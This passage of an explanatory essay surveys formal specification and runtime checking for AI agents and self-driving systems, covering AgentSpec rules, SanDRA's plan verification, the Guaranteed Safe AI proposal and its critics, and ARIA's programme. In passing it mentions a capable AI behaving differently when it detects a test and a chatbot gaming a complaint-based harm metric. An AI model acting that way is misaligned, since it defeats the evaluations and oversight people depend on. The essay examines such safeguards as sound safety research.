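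Kapoor and colleagues didn't test the method on pedestrians or road traffic. Its 90% guarantee applies only if new recordings resemble the old ones, so a threshold set in summer might not work for people in winter coats. They acknowledge that people can't fully interpret these predicates. An engineer can define "pedestrian" by choosing pictures, but a regulator who reads the formula and looks at the same pictures can't tell whether the definition covers a child on a scooter.

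## Extending the method to AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model works in a loop. After the user gives an instruction, the model chooses an action, such as running code or making a payment, and a tool carries it out. The model then reads the result and chooses another action, until it judges the task finished.

A car's software mainly controls speed and steering, and everyone agrees that it shouldn't hit people, but an agent with access to a computer can do almost anything a program can do. The instruction "Tidy up my project folder" might call for deleting a hundred files or none. The same action can also be right in one place and wrong in another. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that adjusts doses of medicine without asking anyone, which a research lab might permit and a hospital might not.

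### A trigger, a condition and a response

AgentSpec is a language in which each organisation can write limits for its own agents. Two of its three authors had worked on LawBreaker, the program that searches for ways a car can break traffic law. A rule that makes a coding agent ask before it deletes files looks like this:

```
rule @confirm_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
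end
```

The trigger is an event, here the moment before the agent runs a Python program. The condition is a predicate that is true if the program contains a command that deletes files. The response is to pause until the user approves or refuses. AgentSpec can also end the task, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. Reconsidering gives the weakest protection because it depends on the model's judgement.

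In temporal logic, the rule would be roughly:

G ( about to run code ∧ code deletes files → user has approved )

AgentSpec checks a rule every time its trigger occurs, so people writing rules can't forget the "always". Omitting it was the most common mistake among the students who wrote temporal logic for Greenman and colleagues. AgentSpec has no "eventually", but a rule can run a check when the agent is about to finish.

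The language is easy to read because the difficult part is inside the predicates. In another example, an agent must ask before it sends money to anyone outside the user's family. The rule takes a few lines, but someone has to tell the program who is in the family and which of two people called Bob is the user's son.

### Code, kitchens and cars

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). The paper's headline figure of over 90% fits these counts if one excludes two categories whose programs lacked the intended fault. For one kind of security flaw, the rule flagged only 3 of 25 programs, and the paper doesn't state whether the other 22 were harmless.

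The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, so the test provides no evidence of whether the rule against deleting them would work.

The researchers acted as the user, studying each flagged program and letting 58 of the 333 run because those 58 could do no harm. Ordinary users would be less careful and would see many more false alarms, because most of the files an agent deletes in normal work are ones its user wants deleted. After approving forty deletions in a row, a user may not read the next request. Wang and colleagues didn't test the coding rules on ordinary tasks, so the number of interruptions is unknown.

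The test with household robots did include harmless tasks. Without the rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks (such as pouring water onto a laptop) in a category. With the rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, prevented 96 hazards. This is a good result for a dozen rules, but a kitchen contains many unlisted objects, and the rule blocks pouring onto them even when it would be safe.

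The driving test used Apollo, the Baidu software that LawBreaker had also tested. With AgentSpec enforcing the rules, Apollo obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios, but both the scenarios and the rules came from an earlier project on repairing Apollo's violations. The result shows that AgentSpec can apply known corrections, but the test did not measure how many other situations need correcting.

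Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Writing the rules takes much longer, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them from examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robots, they had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, so they missed more than a quarter of the dangerous cases. (The paper elsewhere gives the 96% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which can't be right if the recall is 71%.)

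Some rules were too strict and others too permissive. One banned all pouring, even onto houseplants, and another didn't prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. A driving rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres. o1 was a leading model at the time, and newer ones may do better.

### Checking a plan before carrying it out

AgentSpec's deletion rule looks at one action at a time, whereas a dangerous plan may begin with a harmless action. *SanDRA*, in which a language model proposes what a car should do, checks the next few seconds of driving:

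1. The model reads a description of the traffic and ranks three choices. Each combines a speed action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right).
2. A program turns each choice into a formula. "Stop", for example, becomes FG (standing still), which means that the car eventually comes to rest and stays there.
3. The program works out every position and speed the car could reach while it satisfies the formula, obeys the traffic rules and stays clear of other vehicles.
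4. If nothing is left at some moment, the choice is impossible to carry out safely, and the program tries the next one. If all three fail, the car follows an emergency plan.

In one test, a car approached a junction with the instruction "drive faster". The model ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first, but after 2.4 seconds every position the car could reach overlapped with the vehicle ahead. The second choice also failed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, was safe but not legal, because the car was already going too fast to keep the required distance without braking harder than the rules allow. The emergency plan then brought the car to a halt.

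The researchers compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving agent that relies on a language model to judge safety, in six-second motorway simulations. In the setting where DiLu did worst, it avoided a collision in 53% of runs, while SanDRA avoided one in every run. To do so, SanDRA had to allow for everything the other vehicles might do within its assumptions. When it left out the traffic rules and considered only the other vehicles' most likely movements, its success rate fell to 73%, because its checks, though just as exact, relied on wrong assumptions about other drivers.

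With the traffic rules included, the car covered only 70 metres in that setting, compared with 95 in DiLu's successful runs. It used emergency braking about a quarter of the time, partly because the simulations often began with the car too close to the one ahead. Even then, only about 21 of the 30 time steps were both legal and free of collisions, compared with 8 for DiLu.

Putting the traffic rules into the model's instructions made little difference to the safety of its choices, which is a good reason to check those choices separately. The check took 0.03 seconds, while the larger of the two language models needed over 5 seconds to answer. Checking all 12 combinations without a language model was also faster than waiting for the model's answer. The language model can still help choose among the safe options, for example to suit a passenger who wants a gentle ride.

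SanDRA works because a car chooses among 12 actions and its movements follow well-known equations, but no comparable equations describe what happens after an agent sends an email.

### A guarantee for any AI system

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same kind of check for AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. Seshia and Wing are among the 17 authors, and the proposal closely resembles the question that Seshia asks about a braking car. It has three parts:

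- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. It takes the place of the environment E.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It corresponds to the property φ, and the paper says that society should ideally set the level of risk by collective deliberation.
- A verifier produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. The evidence may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure, and other people must be able to check it.

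The case for extending formal specification to AI agents rests on the limits of testing, which are worse for a capable system because it might behave differently when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% a decade.

They grade each part separately by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales have different lengths, so level 3 on one isn't equivalent to level 3 on another:

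| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | People's intuitive judgements | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, compared with models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formulas for a few limited properties | Random tests built from a template |
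| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formulas that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | An automated search for failures, based on the system's responses |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Formulas that AI assembles from parts people have audited | A search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
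| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. On their separate scale for specifications, the traffic rules in SanDRA fit level 3, and the predicates that Kapoor and colleagues define with pictures fit level 4.

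The guarantee can only be as good as the world model. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for a task of 1,000 steps but only 37% for one of 10,000. Agents that work for days would need a very accurate model.

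People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing each person a range of possible behaviour and requiring the proof to cover all of it, as SanDRA does with other drivers. But a range wide enough to be realistic may leave the agent very few safe actions, just as a car that must allow for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly needs a longer gap than busy traffic usually leaves.

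### What a proof can reach

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that people can prove things only about symbols, not about the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the program was free of certain kinds of internal faults, but it couldn't guarantee a safe landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

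The advocates accept that a proof depends on its model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs to understand only the plan it uses, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

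Some of the disagreement is about what the proposal would guarantee. Dickson thinks its supporters expect proofs that complex systems will never fail. Martinez Suñe, commenting on a copy of the post, replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. The definition in the paper supports Martinez Suñe. But a limit on the probability of failure has to come from a model, and Dickson doubts that anyone can build a model of the dangers that matter most.

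His main example is a virus. He argues that proving an unfamiliar genetic sequence harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting condition. Scientists at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

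A critical reply on the same page points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much narrower, a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The maker could check an order against a definite list without simulating anybody. The correction is fair, and such a machine would be useful, but the reply doesn't answer Dickson's objection to the paper's wider claim that a proof could limit the risk from any given sequence.

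### Harm without a formula

Even a perfect simulation wouldn't settle what counts as harm. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and Dickson doubts that anyone can define misinformation precisely enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, that people disagree about some cases, and that whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful may depend in complicated ways on many facts about the world. One could instead forbid the chatbot to give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to tell what it believes.

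A measurable substitute can fail once a system starts to optimise for it. If a company measured harmful advice by the number of complaints, a chatbot could improve its score by discouraging complaints. Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't remove the problem, since the same choices can fit several sets of preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

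*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, discusses systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on it asked how anyone would write a specification against such exploitation, or model human psychology broadly enough for the proof to be valid. Another critic calls planning for runtime monitoring pointless if one really has a guarantee, but a monitor can detect when one of the guarantee's assumptions fails. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their example of a self-driving car, along with a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

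### Whose system the proof describes

A customer would also need to know that the proof applies to the system she is using. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company's proof is about that program or another one. Bing's users had a similar problem with its privacy rules. Dickson concludes that guarantees would require continuous physical inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building systems from simple hardware parts, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering. This would help, but AI companies would have to replace much of the hardware they use now.

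### The move towards software

Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he expected it to be much less useful for modelling the world, at least until AI was far more capable than people. Later work fits that division fairly well. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, an advocate describes extracting the method that a trained system had learned for adding numbers, turning it into ordinary code and proving that the code works for all numbers. He calls this a toy example. The specification was also unusually easy, because everybody agrees on what addition is.

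The largest change came at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder where Dalrymple started the Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) reported that it had stopped the selection process for one part of the programme and broadened its plans for verification tools from the control of physical systems to areas that include software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work very quickly. As evidence of what agents can now do, it cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program, a job estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

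On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA presents the change as a response to rapid progress in AI and names cybersecurity as the main application. It doesn't concede that the original aim was impossible, but the programme has moved towards the kind of work its critics already supported. Dickson recommends more verification of code, especially for power plants and water treatment. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but says this can't replace work on AI safety.

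His distinction matters especially for agents. A bank could prove that its software always transfers the exact amount requested to the account requested, but an agent asked to pay Bob could still use it to pay a different Bob.
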